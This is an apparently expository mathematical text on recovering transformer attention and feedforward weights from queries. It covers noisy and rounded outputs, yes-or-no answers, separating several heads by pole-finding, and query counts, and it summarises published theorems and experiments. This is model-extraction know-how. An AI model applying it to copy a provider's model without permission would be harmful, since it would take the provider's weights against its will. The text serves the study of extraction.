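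Cai and Zhang tested this on 100 by 100 matrices with singular values 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, using 2,000 rank-one measurements of each. They recovered matrices of rank up to 4 exactly, which again fits the rate of 5rd. At higher ranks, the error grew gradually. For rank 10, the six singular values after the fourth add up to 2.24, so T/√r is 1.12 with r = 4. The whole matrix has length 1.71, and even the best rank-4 approximation has an error of 0.92. A learner who assumed rank 4 would get a poor copy of W in this example because the singular values fall off slowly. The saving is worthwhile only if the omitted singular values are small.

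A learner can estimate the error without knowing W. For a random normal probe, the square of the prediction error a^T D b is on average equal to the squared length of D. With 1,000 fresh probes, the average of these squares has a standard error of at most 9% of that squared length. If the error is too large, the learner can add measurements and solve again.

Assuming rank 32 instead of 128 would cut the row-and-column count at d = 4096 from 1,032,192 to 261,120. But Proposition 2.1 doesn't cover row-and-column reconstruction. In that method, the omitted singular values act like measurement errors, which a badly conditioned corner block can magnify. The learner has to use the full rank for exact recovery.

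## Noise, rounding and coarse answers

The query counts so far assume exact outputs. Computers round every output, and a provider may also add noise or return only a yes or no. Small errors matter more here than in most linear problems, because the learner must apply the inverse sigmoid to each answer to get a linear equation, which amplifies the errors.

### Saturation

Let t = a^T W b, so that the first token's attention weight is p = σ(t). The inverse sigmoid multiplies a small error in the learner's estimate of p by its slope, 1/(p(1 − p)) = e^t + 2 + e^(−t). The slope is 4 at t = 0, about 150 at t = 5 and about 22,000 at t = 10. It has no upper limit, so even a tiny error in p can cause a very large error in t.

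Saturation is the extreme case. Double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, has no numbers between 1 and about 1 − 10^(−16). Since σ(t) is about e^(−t) below 1, it rounds to exactly 1 once t exceeds about 37, and all larger values of t give the same output. Rounding can also erase the effect of weights close to 0. The format can store a weight of 10^(−30), but the head multiplies it by a^T v and adds b^T v, and the sum rounds to b^T v.

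In the earlier example, both rows of W are (0.25, 1), v = (1, 2), a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), so t = −1.5 and the output is −0.4527. If the learner multiplies a and b by 6, t becomes −54, the weight is about 3.5 × 10^(−24), and the output is −6, which is just b^T v. Every other matrix for which t is below −40 gives the same output.

When a and b have independent standard normal entries, the standard deviation of t equals the length of W. In their experiments, Kim and Kim draw the entries of W from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so W has a length of about √d. At d = 4096 this is 64, and about 56% of standard normal probes would give a t above 37 or below −37. Kim and Kim avoid this by using basis vectors with lengths between 1 and 2, compared with about 64 for standard normal vectors. With these shorter vectors, the standard deviation of t at d = 4096 would be at most about 0.06.

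### Theorem 6.1: recovery from approximate outputs

The learner can control the size of t by scaling the probe. If it sends the token sa + qb followed by qb, the attention weight becomes σ(sq a^T W b). If the learner knows that the length of W is at most B, then a^T W b lies between −B and B for unit vectors a and b. Setting sq = 1/(2B) keeps the scaled measurement between −1/2 and 1/2 and the attention weight between 0.378 and 0.622. The slope of the inverse of σ is at most 4.26 in that range.

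Bhattamishra and colleagues build their Theorem 6.1 on this idea. Every answer may differ from the true output by up to a tolerance τ. Repeating a query returns the same answer, so the learner cannot average the errors away. The theorem assumes that the length of W is at most a known B ≥ 2, that v is nonzero with length at most 1, and that each entry of v is either zero or at least a margin μ in absolute value.

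Under these conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds v to within ε_v and W to within ε_W, both measured as lengths, provided that τ is at most a constant times the smallest of

μ, ε_v/√d and με_W/(B^2 d).

It uses d + d^2 queries, the same number as the exact column-by-column method. The proof follows the error through each step of the calculation.

1. The learner sends each e_i alone and reads v_i with an error of at most τ. The error in the whole vector is then at most √d τ. If τ is at most μ/2, the learner can also tell which entries are zero, and its estimates of the others are at least μ/2 in size.
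2. To find W_ij when v_i is not zero, it sends e_i/B + e_j/2 followed by e_j/2. The true output is v_j/2 + σ(W_ij/(2B)) v_i/B. The learner subtracts its estimate of v_j/2 and divides by its estimate of v_i/B. The resulting attention weight has an error of at most (3B + 2)τ/μ.
3. If this estimate falls outside the range from 0.378 to 0.622, the learner moves it to the nearest endpoint. The true weight lies inside the range, so this never increases the error. The inverse sigmoid then multiplies the error by less than 5.
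4. Dividing by sq multiplies the error by 2B. The total error in W_ij is at most 10B(3B + 2)τ/μ, which is no more than 40B^2 τ/μ. If this is at most ε_W/d for each of the d^2 entries, the error in W has a length of at most ε_W.

When v_i is zero, the learner measures W_ij + W_pj for some p with nonzero v_p and subtracts its estimate of W_pj, as in the exact case. The subtraction roughly doubles the error. The sum W_ij + W_pj can also reach √2 B, which is outside the safe range, so the learner should shrink these probes by a factor of √2. The published proof omits this adjustment, but the adjustment changes only the constants.

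A large head requires very high accuracy. Let d = 4096 and B = 64, and suppose the entries of v all have size 1/64, which gives v a length of 1. To recover W with an error of 1% of B, the proof's constants require τ to be about 7 × 10^(−12). If the entries of v were normally distributed instead, the smallest would typically have a size of about 5 × 10^(−6), and the required τ would fall to about 2 × 10^(−15).

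Theorem 6.1 covers only the method that measures W entry by entry, not the low-rank method of Theorem 5.1, which needs exact outputs.

### Choosing better scales

Bhattamishra and colleagues aimed to show that a polynomially small tolerance is enough, and their scales are not the most accurate possible. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are derived from the probe formula and are not results from their paper.

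Suppose the learner knows v and the output has a small error η. Dividing by s a^T v turns this into an error of η/(s a^T v) in the attention weight. The inverse sigmoid multiplies it by the slope, and dividing by sq gives the error in a^T W b:

error ≈ slope × η / (s^2 q |a^T v|).

The table shows the exact error for the same example, where a^T W b = −1.5 and a^T v = 3, when the output is too high by 0.001. The formula gives almost the same values except in the fourth row, where it gives 0.45 because the slope changes too quickly for the approximation to hold.

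| s | q | Scaled measurement | Attention weight | Error in a^T W b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.463 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 3 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 6 | −9 | 0.00012 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.00022 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.000022 |

In the first four rows only q changes. If q is too small, the attention weight stays close to 1/2 whatever W is, and dividing by q magnifies the error. If q is too large, the sigmoid saturates. With q = 6, an output error of −0.001 would make the estimated weight negative, so its logarithm would be undefined. For a given s, the error is smallest when the scaled measurement has a magnitude of about 1.54. A learner can get close to this by measuring roughly with a small q and then repeating the probe with a better one. Adjusting q this way matters for large matrices, because a typical entry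 of W is about d times smaller than the length of W. With B = 64 and d = 4096, the scaling in Theorem 6.1 gives a typical measurement of 0.0001.

In the last two rows, sq stays at 1 while s increases. The attention weight doesn't change, but the scalars that the two tokens contribute lie further apart, so a fixed error in the output causes an error in a^T W b proportional to 1/s. Kim and Kim prove the same invariance for several heads. Stretching the difference between the tokens and shrinking the last token by the same factor leaves every attention weight unchanged.

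Theorem 6.1 uses s = 1/B and q = 1/2. With s = 1 and q = 1/(2B), the same error chain allows a tolerance of order με_W/(Bd), which is larger by a factor of B. Increasing s further raises the tolerance more. A larger s also lets the learner measure v more accurately, since the token se_i returns s v_i and an error of τ in the answer becomes an error of τ/s in v_i. A learner who can send arbitrarily large inputs can therefore recover W as accurately as it likes, even if the provider rounds a bare attention head's outputs to a fixed number of decimals.

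Two practical limits stop this. A bound on the inputs caps s, and many models contain normalisation layers that rescale each token to a standard length, so the learner cannot control s.

The other limit is relative rounding. Floating-point formats keep a certain number of significant digits, so the rounding error grows with the output, and the output grows with s. Let u be the relative rounding error. For large s, the output is close to s p a^T v, so p has an error of about up. Multiplying by the slope and dividing by sq gives

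error ≈ u / (sq(1 − p)),

which no longer falls as s grows with sq held constant. In a 16-bit format with u ≈ 0.0005, the example has an error of up to 0.0006 even for very large s. In double precision, the corresponding figure is about 10^(−16). Recovery from low-precision outputs can still produce a useful copy: for complete transformer blocks, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* reports output errors of around 10^(−3) at 16 bits and below 10^(−6) at 32 bits. With several heads, however, Kim and Kim's method mostly failed beyond the smallest models when they rounded the answers to double precision.

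The learner can also avoid depending on the margin μ, which matters because the probes use the vectors e_i, whose inner products with v are the entries of v. Other vectors can avoid small inner products. If v = (0, 2), e_1 has inner product 0 with v, but (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 both have inner product √2. In d dimensions, the learner first estimates v, then chooses orthonormal vectors a_1, ..., a_d, each with an inner product of about ‖v‖/√d with v, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It sends each a_i alone to measure a_i^T v precisely, then measures a_i^T W e_j for all i and j. Rotating back to the original coordinates doesn't change the length of the error. This takes d extra queries and replaces μ with roughly ‖v‖/√d. If the entries of v are normally distributed and d = 4096, that is about 3,000 times the smallest entry in absolute value.

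### Noise in low-rank recovery

Cai and Zhang analysed rank-one measurements of a low-rank matrix W with noise added directly to a^T W b. In their Theorem 2.3, the learner receives a_k^T W b_k + z_k for k = 1, ..., m, where a_k and b_k have standard normal entries and the z_k are independent normal errors with standard deviation ν. Once m is at least a constant times rd, the error in W has a length of order ν√(rd/m), so four times as many measurements halve the error. This rate omits a logarithmic term that matters only when the rank is small.

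No method can do much better, because by their Theorem 2.4 every method has an expected squared error of at least ν^2 rd/(2m) on some matrix of rank r. With m = 5rd, that is a root-mean-square error of at least 0.32ν.

The solver in Theorem 2.3 still minimises the nuclear norm, but the equations no longer have to hold exactly. For a candidate matrix M, the residuals are the differences between the measurements and a_k^T M b_k. Cai and Zhang require the average absolute residual to be at most ν. They also multiply each residual by its matrix a_k b_k^T, add up the results and limit the largest singular value of the sum. In simulations with 50 by 50 matrices of rank 4, the limit on the average worked better than the limit on the singular value when there were few measurements, and using both worked better still. With many measurements, the limit on the singular value worked better than the limit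 on the average, and using both did as well as the singular-value limit alone.

An attention head doesn't produce noise of this kind, because the error in each measurement depends on the slope of the inverse sigmoid and on a_k^T v, and rounding errors are not independent normal variables. Neither Cai and Zhang nor Bhattamishra and colleagues cover this case. The following argument combines their results to sketch what a low-rank version of Theorem 6.1 would need, but it is not a published theorem.

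The analysis starts from Cai and Zhang's Lemma 7.8, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors. Suppose the measurements satisfy RUB with suitable constants and their errors average at most λ in absolute value. If the learner takes the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those whose average absolute residual is at most λ, the error in W is at most a constant times λ, so the learner only has to keep the average measurement error small. For example, if RUB holds at rank 16r with constants 0.33 and 1.01, the constant in the error bound is about 52.

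Saturation is the easier obstacle to avoid. For standard normal a and b, a^T W b can be much larger than the length of W, but large multiples are exponentially rare. With 2.6 million probes, the probability that any of the values exceeds 25 times the length of W is below 0.1%. The learner can therefore keep every measurement in the safe range by reducing sq by a factor of order log m from its value for unit vectors.

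Division by a_k^T v is harder to control. This number is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖v‖, so it is sometimes very close to zero. Among 2.6 million probes, the smallest absolute value is typically around 5 × 10^(−7) ‖v‖, and dividing by it magnifies an output error about two million times. Because 1/|a_k^T v| has an infinite expected value, a few probes with divisors near zero can dominate the average error.

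One remedy is to discard probes with a small a_k^T v, but the remaining vectors no longer have the distribution the recovery theorem assumes. Their component along v lies outside an interval around zero, so their entries depend on one another. Cai and Zhang's Theorem 3.1 allows other symmetric distributions with light tails, but it requires independent entries with the same distribution. Discarding saturated probes would be worse, because W determines which probes saturate.

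The learner can keep the normal distribution by making a few more queries. Let g be a vector of length 2 in the direction of the estimated v, so that g^T v is about 2‖v‖. Whenever |a^T v| is below 0.1‖v‖, the learner measures (a + g)^T W b and g^T W b separately and subtracts the second from the first. Both probes have denominators far from zero, and the difference is a^T W b, the original measurement. About 8% of the probes need this extra query, so the total number of queries rises by about 8%.

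If the learner also measures v with one-token queries of length √d, the length that normal vectors typically have, the output tolerance only has to be of order

ε‖v‖/(B log m)

for an error of ε in W. This is a weaker requirement than in Theorem 6.1, partly because the probes are much longer. As before, longer vectors reduce the effect of additive errors but not of relative rounding.

More measurements reduce the effect of independent random noise, but they don't reduce this bound. Errors within a fixed tolerance may make all the answers, including the additional ones, consistent with a slightly different matrix. Cai and Zhang similarly note that an earlier bound for symmetric matrices doesn't shrink with more measurements when the average size of the errors is constant.

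Recovering W from whole rows and columns makes the denominators easier to manage. The method uses each left-hand vector many times, so the learner can choose these vectors once, making sure that none is nearly orthogonal to v. If the remaining errors behave like independent normal noise, Wagner and Zuk's error bound applies.

### Yes-or-no answers

Some classifiers return only a label. Bhattamishra and colleagues model this with a membership query, which returns 1 if the attention head's output is positive and 0 otherwise. The learner cannot find the length of v from these answers, because doubling v doubles every output without changing its sign. They therefore set the length to 1 and recover only the direction of v, along with W.

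The learner can no longer compute an attention weight from a single answer, so it searches for an input where the answer changes. It sends s e_i + q e_j followed by q e_j, and varies q while keeping the product sq equal to a constant c. The attention weight is σ(c W_ij) for every q. Since s = c/q, the output is

q v_j + (c/q) σ(c W_ij) v_i.

The learner gives c the sign that makes the two terms pull in opposite directions, and sets its size to 1/(2B) to avoid saturation. For small q the second term is larger, and for large q the first. The output therefore changes sign exactly once, at the point where

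σ(c W_ij) = −q^2 v_j / (c v_i).

The learner finds this point by bisection, testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the change. It then computes W_ij from q and its estimate of v_j/v_i.

For example, let both rows of W be (0.25, 1) and v_2/v_1 = 2, with v_1 positive. To find W_12 with B = 2, the learner sets c = −0.25 and sends (−0.25/q, q) followed by (0, q). The answer is 0 at q = 0.2 and 1 at q = 0.25, so it changes somewhere between them. The midpoint, 0.225, gives an estimate of 1.54 for W_12, far from the true value of 1. Halving the interval ten more times reduces the error to at most about 0.0015. The answer changes exactly where 8q^2 = σ(−0.25), at q ≈ 0.2339.

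Their Theorem B.1 requires every entry of v to be at least μ in absolute value, so v can't contain any zeros. With real-valued answers, the learner needed v_i to be nonzero, or had to add another vector to e_i, but v_j could be anything. Here both v_i and v_j have to be nonzero, because otherwise the output never changes sign.

For an error of at most ε_W in W and a failure probability of at most δ, the number of queries is of order

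(d/ε_v^2) log(d^2/δ) + d^2 log(d/(ε_W μ)), where ε_v = ε_W μ^3/(40Bd).

The first term counts the queries used to estimate v, and the second counts those used for the bisection. To estimate v, the learner sends random unit vectors x as single tokens, multiplies each by the sign of the output and averages the results. The expected value of this average points in the direction of v, but the average converges slowly and the theorem requires a very accurate estimate. With d = 4096, B = 64, μ = 1/64 and ε_W = 0.64, the first term exceeds 10^28 queries, while the bisection needs roughly 50 queries per entry of W, or about 800 million.

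The learner can avoid this very large first term by using bisection to find v as well. (This improvement and the next two are again derivations, not part of the theorem.) The learner picks an index p where v_p is not zero and sends the single token e_i − λe_p for different values of λ. The output is v_i − λv_p, which changes sign at λ = v_i/v_p. Reaching the accuracy the theorem requires takes about 50 queries per entry, or around 200,000 in total.

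Once the learner knows the direction of v, it can also drop the requirement that every entry be nonzero. It replaces e_i and e_j with orthonormal vectors that all have the same inner product with v, as it does when answers are real-valued.

Low rank reduces the number of queries here too. Bisection works for any a and b whose inner products with v are not zero, so the learner can measure just enough rows and columns to reconstruct W. For r = 128, this takes about 1.03 million measurements, or roughly 50 million yes-or-no queries at 50 per measurement. The reconstruction may magnify the remaining errors, so each bisection may need some extra steps. Each extra step halves the interval for q, so greater accuracy takes few additional queries.

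The factor of about 50 comes mostly from the limited information in each answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so learning 20 bits of an arbitrary number takes at least 20 answers. Kim and Kim extend the bisection method to several heads, but only under further assumptions about the model.

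## Several heads

An attention layer usually contains several heads. They take the same tokens as input, but each has its own score matrix W_h and value vector v_h. Both Bhattamishra et al. and Kim and Kim study a layer that returns a single number, the sum of its H heads' outputs. If H = d/r, where r is the head dimension, a layer with d = 4096 and r = 128 has 32 heads.

### Why the inverse sigmoid no longer works

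The two-token query, a + b followed by b, now returns

y = b^T (v_1 + ... + v_H) + σ(a^T W_1 b) a^T v_1 + ... + σ(a^T W_H b) a^T v_H.

One-token queries reveal only the sum of the heads' value vectors. With two heads, the learner therefore doesn't know how a^T (v_1 + v_2) divides between them, and the measurements a^T W_1 b and a^T W_2 b are also unknown.

For example, let d = 2, v_1 = (3, 1) and v_2 = (−1, 2). Let the first column of W_1 be (log 2, log 4) and the first column of W_2 be (0, log 5). With a = b = (1, 0), the measurements are log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the first head and 0 for the second. The two heads give the first token weights of 2/3 and 1/2, respectively, and the output is 2 + (2/3) × 3 − (1/2) × 1 = 3.5. A learner who mistakes the layer for a single head with value vector (2, 3) subtracts 2, divides by 2 and gets 0.75. The inverse sigmoid of 0.75 is about 1.10, which doesn't match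 either head's measurement, their sum or their average. If the first head's weight rose to 0.95, the same calculation would give 1.175, which is outside the sigmoid's range.

Sending more two-token queries doesn't always help. Suppose two heads have the same value vector v but opposite score matrices, W and −W. Let t = a^T W b. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, every two-token query returns 2b^T v + a^T v, whatever W is. If the query includes a second copy of b, the output can depend on W. When t = log 2, the first token's weights in the two heads are 1/2 and 1/5, which add up to 0.7. When t = 0, both weights are 1/3, and they add up to about 0.67.

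### What the outputs determine

Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that when heads have the same score matrix, only the sum of their value vectors affects the output, so even longer queries cannot separate the vectors. For instance, two such heads with value vectors (1, 2) and (3, −1) produce the same outputs as two with (4, 1) and (0, 0).

Bhattamishra and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that the token space splits into H orthogonal subspaces and that each head responds only to the part of a token in its own subspace. If all tokens in a query lie in one subspace, the other heads contribute zero, and the learner can recover that subspace's head with the single-head method. Repeating this for all H subspaces, each of dimension r = d/H, takes d + dr queries, or 528,384 at d = 4096 and r = 128.

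However, the learner must know a basis for each subspace. Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that second derivatives of the output could reveal the subspaces, using algorithms that block-diagonalize several matrices at once. But they note that value queries give the derivatives only approximately, and that coinciding eigenvalues can make the blocks ambiguous. The assumption is also strong, because W_h = K_h^T Q_h does not require a head's keys and queries to use the same directions, or those directions to be orthogonal to the ones other heads use.

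Kim and Kim need no subspaces. They aim to recover a canonical representation instead of the original heads. To construct it, they merge all heads that have the same score matrix, add their value vectors, and discard any merged head whose sum is zero. If two heads share W and have value vectors (1, 2) and (3, −1), they become one head with value vector (4, 1). If the value vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), both heads disappear, because their contributions to the output always cancel. Two heads in a trained layer are unlikely to have exactly the same score matrix, so the canonical heads will normally be the original ones in an unknown order. From here on, H is the number of canonical heads.

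Kim and Kim prove that two layers have the same canonical representation exactly when they give the same output on every three-token input. The proof uses inputs made of the token ta + b followed by two copies of b, for every real number t. A head with s = a^T W_h b contributes a multiple of t e^(st)/(2 + e^(st)). If t may take complex values, this expression becomes infinite at t = (log 2 + iπk)/s for every odd integer k. The contributions of heads with different s become infinite at different values of t, so they cannot cancel each other. Fefferman and Markel used infinities in the same way for tanh networks. With only one copy of b, log 2 becomes log 1 = 0, so s and −s share all their infinities. This is why two-token queries cannot detect the pair W and −W. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) adapts the three-token argument to layers that return a full vector for every token.

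### Separating the heads by repeating a token

The uniqueness proof compares outputs on infinitely many inputs, so it doesn't give the learner a procedure. Kim and Kim's algorithm instead varies the number of copies of b. The learner sends a + b followed by n copies of b. In head h, the first token's score exceeds the score of each copy by a^T W_h b. Writing ρ_h for exp(a^T W_h b), the first token's weight is ρ_h/(n + ρ_h). Subtracting the one-token output for b leaves

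R(n) = c_1 ρ_1/(n + ρ_1) + ... + c_H ρ_H/(n + ρ_H), where c_h = a^T v_h.

As a function of n, this is a ratio of two polynomials. Its poles, the points where the denominator is zero, are n = −ρ_1, ..., −ρ_H, one for each head. No query can contain a negative number of tokens, but the learner can work out the whole function from its values at n = 1, ..., 2H and then calculate the poles.

In the example, the learner sends (2, 0) followed by one to four copies of (1, 0). The one-token output for (1, 0) is 2.

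| Copies of (1, 0) | Output | R(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.1667 | 1.1667 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

With two heads, R(n) has the form (p_1 n + p_0)/(n^2 + q_1 n + q_0). Multiplying by the denominator gives p_1 n + p_0 = R(n)(n^2 + q_1 n + q_0), which is linear in the four unknown coefficients. The four rows of the table therefore give four linear equations, and their solution is

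R(n) = (5n + 4)/(n^2 + 3n + 2) = 6/(n + 2) − 1/(n + 1).

The poles are −2 and −1, so ρ is 2 for one head and 1 for the other, and the measurements are log 2 and log 1 = 0. The numerators, or residues, are 6 and −1, and each equals c_h ρ_h. Dividing by ρ_h gives 3 and −1, the first entries of the two value vectors. The learner thus recovers both numbers for each head from the same queries.

In general, 2H values are enough because two different functions of this form cannot agree at 2H points. If they did, cross-multiplying would give a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2H − 1 with 2H zeros. If the learner knows only an upper bound H_0 on H, it can use up to 2H_0 copies of b and look for the lowest denominator degree that fits all the values.

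### Matching the heads

Each pair a, b gives the learner a list of H measurements in no particular order. To assemble W_1, the learner must know which number in each list belongs to the first head.

Kim and Kim solve this by also decoding sums of directions. For a fixed b, the measurement for a_1 + a_2 is the sum of the measurements for a_1 and a_2 only within the same head, where the corresponding values of ρ therefore multiply. In the example, the learner has found 2 and 1 with a_1 = (1, 0). It finds 4 and 5 with a_2 = (0, 1), and 8 and 5 with a_1 + a_2 = (1, 1). Since 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 5 = 5, the 2 belongs with the 4 and the 1 with the 5. The other pairing would have given 10 and 4. The value numbers that come with 4 and 5 are 1 and 2, so the learner now has v_1 = (3, 1) and v_2 = (−1, 2).

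The same step works on the right-hand side, where the learner decodes b_1 + b_j to match the measurements for b_j with those for b_1. Once the learner has a_i^T W_h b_j for a full basis on each side, it can solve for every W_h by linear algebra, as with one head.

The bases must avoid three coincidences. Two heads may have the same measurement for some pair, which merges their poles. A head may have a^T v_h = 0, which removes its pole. Numbers from different heads may also happen to add up as if they came from the same head. Kim and Kim choose both bases at random and prove that, for any given layer, each of these coincidences has probability zero.

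### Counting the queries

The algorithm decodes d^2 pairs of basis vectors, d − 1 sums on the left and d(d − 1) sums on the right, for a total of 2d^2 − 1 decodings with 2H queries each. It also sends a single one-token query, since it can compute the other one-token outputs after recovering the value vectors. The total is

2H(2d^2 − 1) + 1 = 4Hd^2 − 2H + 1.

The example takes 29 queries to recover 12 unknown numbers. At d = 4096 and H = 32, the learner needs about 2.15 billion queries, roughly four per unknown. The longest query has 2H + 1 tokens, or 65 here, and the learner can choose all queries in advance.

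Half of these queries are needed only when some heads have the same value vector. The number a^T v_h doesn't depend on b, so if the value vectors all differ, the learner can use it to recognise each head whenever b changes, and can skip the d(d − 1) sums on the right. That leaves 2H(d^2 + d − 1) + 1 queries, about 1.07 billion in the same layer. This shortcut follows from the formulas above and isn't in Kim and Kim's paper.

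### Low-rank heads

Kim and Kim's Theorem C.4 combines head separation with the low-rank method for a single head. The learner draws L pairs of vectors a_k, b_k with standard normal entries, decodes each pair, matches the results and minimises the nuclear norm separately for each head. The same L pairs work for every head because Cai and Zhang's theorem covers all matrices of rank at most r at once. Adding heads makes each decoding longer but doesn't require more pairs.

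Matching is more expensive here. In the full-rank algorithm, all the measurements share two small sets of basis vectors, while here every pair uses new vectors on both sides. The learner links each new pair to the first pair, a_0 and b_0, through four decodings:

1. a_k with b_0
2. a_0 + a_k with b_0, which matches the heads in the first decoding to those for a_0 with b_0
3. a_k with b_k, which gives the measurements the learner wants
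4. a_k with b_0 + b_k, which matches them to the heads in the first decoding.

Including the one decoding for the first pair, the total is 4L − 3 decodings and 8HL − 6H + 1 queries. The theorem requires L to be at least 2Crd, where C is Cai and Zhang's unspecified constant. L must also be at least d so that the learner can solve for the value vectors. The chance of failure falls exponentially with L.

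The low-rank version uses fewer queries than the full-rank one when L is less than (d^2 + 1)/2. With L = 2Crd, C must be below about d/(4r), which is a quarter of the number of heads if H = d/r. For a single head, C only had to be below d/(2r). C is about 2.5 in Cai and Zhang's simulations, and at that rate a layer needs more than ten heads for the low-rank version to save queries. With 32 heads, the low-rank version needs about 671 million queries, 31% of the full-rank count.

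Row-and-column reconstruction saves much more, although Kim and Kim don't discuss it. The full-rank algorithm already measures each head on a grid of basis vectors, so the learner can decode only the first r rows and columns of the grid and fill in the rest of each head with the formula. This replaces d^2 with r(2d − r) in the query count. Every measured position except the top-left one needs one extra decoding for matching. The table compares the methods at d = 4096, r = 128 and H = 32. The table's last column assumes that the value vectors all differ, so the learner can use them for matching.

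| Method | Formula | Queries | With distinct value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 4Hd^2 − 2H + 1 | 2,147 million | 1,074 million |
| Theorem C.4 with L = 5rd | 8HL − 6H + 1 | 671 million | 168 million |
| Rows and columns | 4Hr(2d − r) − 2H + 1 | 132 million | 66 million |

The counting argument for a single head also applies to the whole layer. The heads have 33 million degrees of freedom in total, so no method can guarantee exact recovery with fewer than 33 million queries. The lowest query count in the table is about twice this minimum.

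Kim and Kim did not test Theorem C.4. All the experiments in their appendix use the full-rank queries, on score matrices with independent random entries, which have full rank. At the largest size they tested, d = 128 with eight heads, if the head dimension were 16 and L = 5rd, the low-rank algorithm would use about 655,000 queries, more than the 524,273 that the full-rank algorithm uses.

### How much precision pole-finding needs

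Locating poles is much more sensitive to errors than inverting a sigmoid. If the first output in the example is 3.5001 instead of 3.5, the poles move to −1.987 and −1.037, and the second head's measurement becomes 0.036 instead of 0, an error 360 times as large as the one in the output. If the output is 3.501, the denominator has no real zeros and the decoding fails. In the earlier single-head example, an output error of 0.001 changed the measurement by only 0.0022.

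For any given layer and probes that avoid the coincidences, Kim and Kim prove that the error in the recovered weights is at most a constant times the output error, as long as the output error is small enough. The constant depends on the layer and can be arbitrarily large. They show that it can be this large with two heads at d = 1, with scores w and w + δ and value numbers 1 and −1. The heads almost cancel, so if no token is larger than 1 in absolute value, the layer's output is never larger than δ. With δ = 10^(−6), a provider whose answers may be off by 10^(−6) can answer zero to every such query whatever w is, so no algorithm can recover w from those answers.

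Yes-or-no answers may not determine the weights, even when they are always correct. Suppose the two heads again have value numbers 1 and −1, with scores w_1 < w_2 that need not be close. Unless all tokens are equal, the output has the opposite sign to the last token, so the learner can find out only which head has the larger score. Kim and Kim's bisection method for several heads therefore requires that the value vectors do not sum to zero, in addition to known bounds on how well the layer's heads can be told apart.

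In their main experiment, Kim and Kim generated 100 random layers for each of eight combinations of d and H and gave the learner answers with 180 significant digits. The learner recovered all heads in all 800 layers, with errors below 10^(−100). At d = 128, the median error was about 10^(−149) with four heads and 10^(−114) with eight, so the calculation lost about 31 and 66 digits respectively. Dimension had a smaller effect. With eight heads, increasing d from 8 to 128 raised the loss by about 14 digits. Double precision provides only about 16 digits. If the loss kept growing at the rate seen between four and eight heads, a layer with 32 heads would need answers with nearly 300 digits, though this is a rough extrapolation from two head counts.

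Kim and Kim then rounded the answers to double precision and changed nothing else, so the learner still used 180-digit arithmetic. They counted a run as successful if it found all heads with an error below 0.01. In a second version, the learner sent every one-token query, because computing the outputs from its estimates of the value vectors would carry errors from one step into the next.

| d | H | 180-digit answers | Double precision | Double precision, all one-token queries sent |
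|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Four extra queries raised the success rate at d = 3 and H = 4 from 1% to 31%, so part of the failure came from how the learner used the answers. But most of it came from rounding to double precision, which causes output errors of around 10^(−16). In a separate test with artificial errors, the weight error was typically 7 million times the output error for d = 3 and H = 2, and about 10^15 times for d = 4 and H = 4. At those ratios, rounding would cause weight errors of about 10^(−9) in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

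Wang and colleagues report a much better result in finite precision than Kim and Kim. They recovered a layer with d = 8 and six heads to an accuracy of 2^(−51), about 4 × 10^(−16), whereas Kim and Kim failed in all 100 runs with d = 8 and only four heads. Zheng and colleagues list double precision for this experiment and describe both algorithms as separating the poles of a rational function built from repeated tokens. The difference in results is therefore more likely due to the weights tested or the choice of inputs than to the basic idea.

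Kim and Kim fixed the length of their probes in advance. Multiplying a by t raises every ρ_h to the power t. The poles crowd together near −1 when t is too small and spread over many orders of magnitude when it is too large, so a learner could lose fewer digits of precision by adjusting t to the layer. No choice of t helps with heads that nearly cancel. The method of Wang and colleagues succeeded on one layer, which does not show how often it works. Zheng and colleagues consider pole-finding numerically unstable and separate the heads of a complete transformer block without it.

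## Feedforward layers: derivatives as measurements

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feedforward layers, which transform each token's vector separately. With one output and no bias terms, the simplest kind computes

f(x) = u_1 φ(w_1^T x) + ... + u_k φ(w_k^T x),

where φ is the activation function, and w_i and u_i are the weight vector and output weight of the i-th of k hidden neurons. As with the ReLU network, the learner can't simply invert φ, because every answer is a sum over the neurons. But comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs also gives a linear measurement. Mathematicians working on the approximation of functions developed this approach more than a decade before the results on attention. It assumes that the learner can query the layer on its own.

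### Finite differences as linear measurements

If the weight vectors are the rows of a k by d matrix A, then f(x) = g(Ax) for some function g of k variables. By the chain rule, the gradient of f at x is A^T ∇g(Ax), which is a linear combination of the weight vectors. The learner picks a direction p and a small step ε, sends x and x + εp, and computes

(f(x + εp) − f(x)) / ε ≈ p^T A^T ∇g(Ax).

The right-hand side is linear in the unknown gradient, and the learner chose its coefficients.

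This equation is only approximate, unlike the one for the attention head. For a single sigmoid neuron with w^T x = 1 and w^T p = 2, the exact derivative along p is 0.3932. With ε = 0.01, the two outputs are 0.73106 and 0.73497, so the estimate is 0.3914. Reducing ε to 0.001 reduces the error to about a tenth of its size. In general, the error is ε/2 times the second derivative of f along p at some point between the two inputs.

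The gradients at n points form the columns of a d by n matrix X. Each is a combination of the same k weight vectors, so X has rank at most k for any n. A finite difference along p at the j-th point measures p^T X e_j, which is a rank-one measurement of a low-rank matrix. The learner can choose p freely, but the vector on the right must be one of e_1, ..., e_n.

### When the weights are sparse

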